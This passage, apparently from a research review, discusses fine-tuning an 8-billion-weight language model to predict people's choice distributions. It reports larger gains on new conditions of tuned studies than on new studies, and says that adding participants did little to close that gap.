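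None of these studies varied the number of experiments used for tuning, which is the closest equivalent to varying the number of choice problems. Oh and Gobet expect a wider range of experiments to help more than additional people, and Kolluri and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Ordinary fine-tuning brought an 8-billion-weight model's predicted distributions 65% closer to people's on new conditions of studies it had been tuned on, but only 30% closer on new studies. Adding participants from the same studies did little to close that gap, since the gains on new studies also stopped once about 10% of participants were included.
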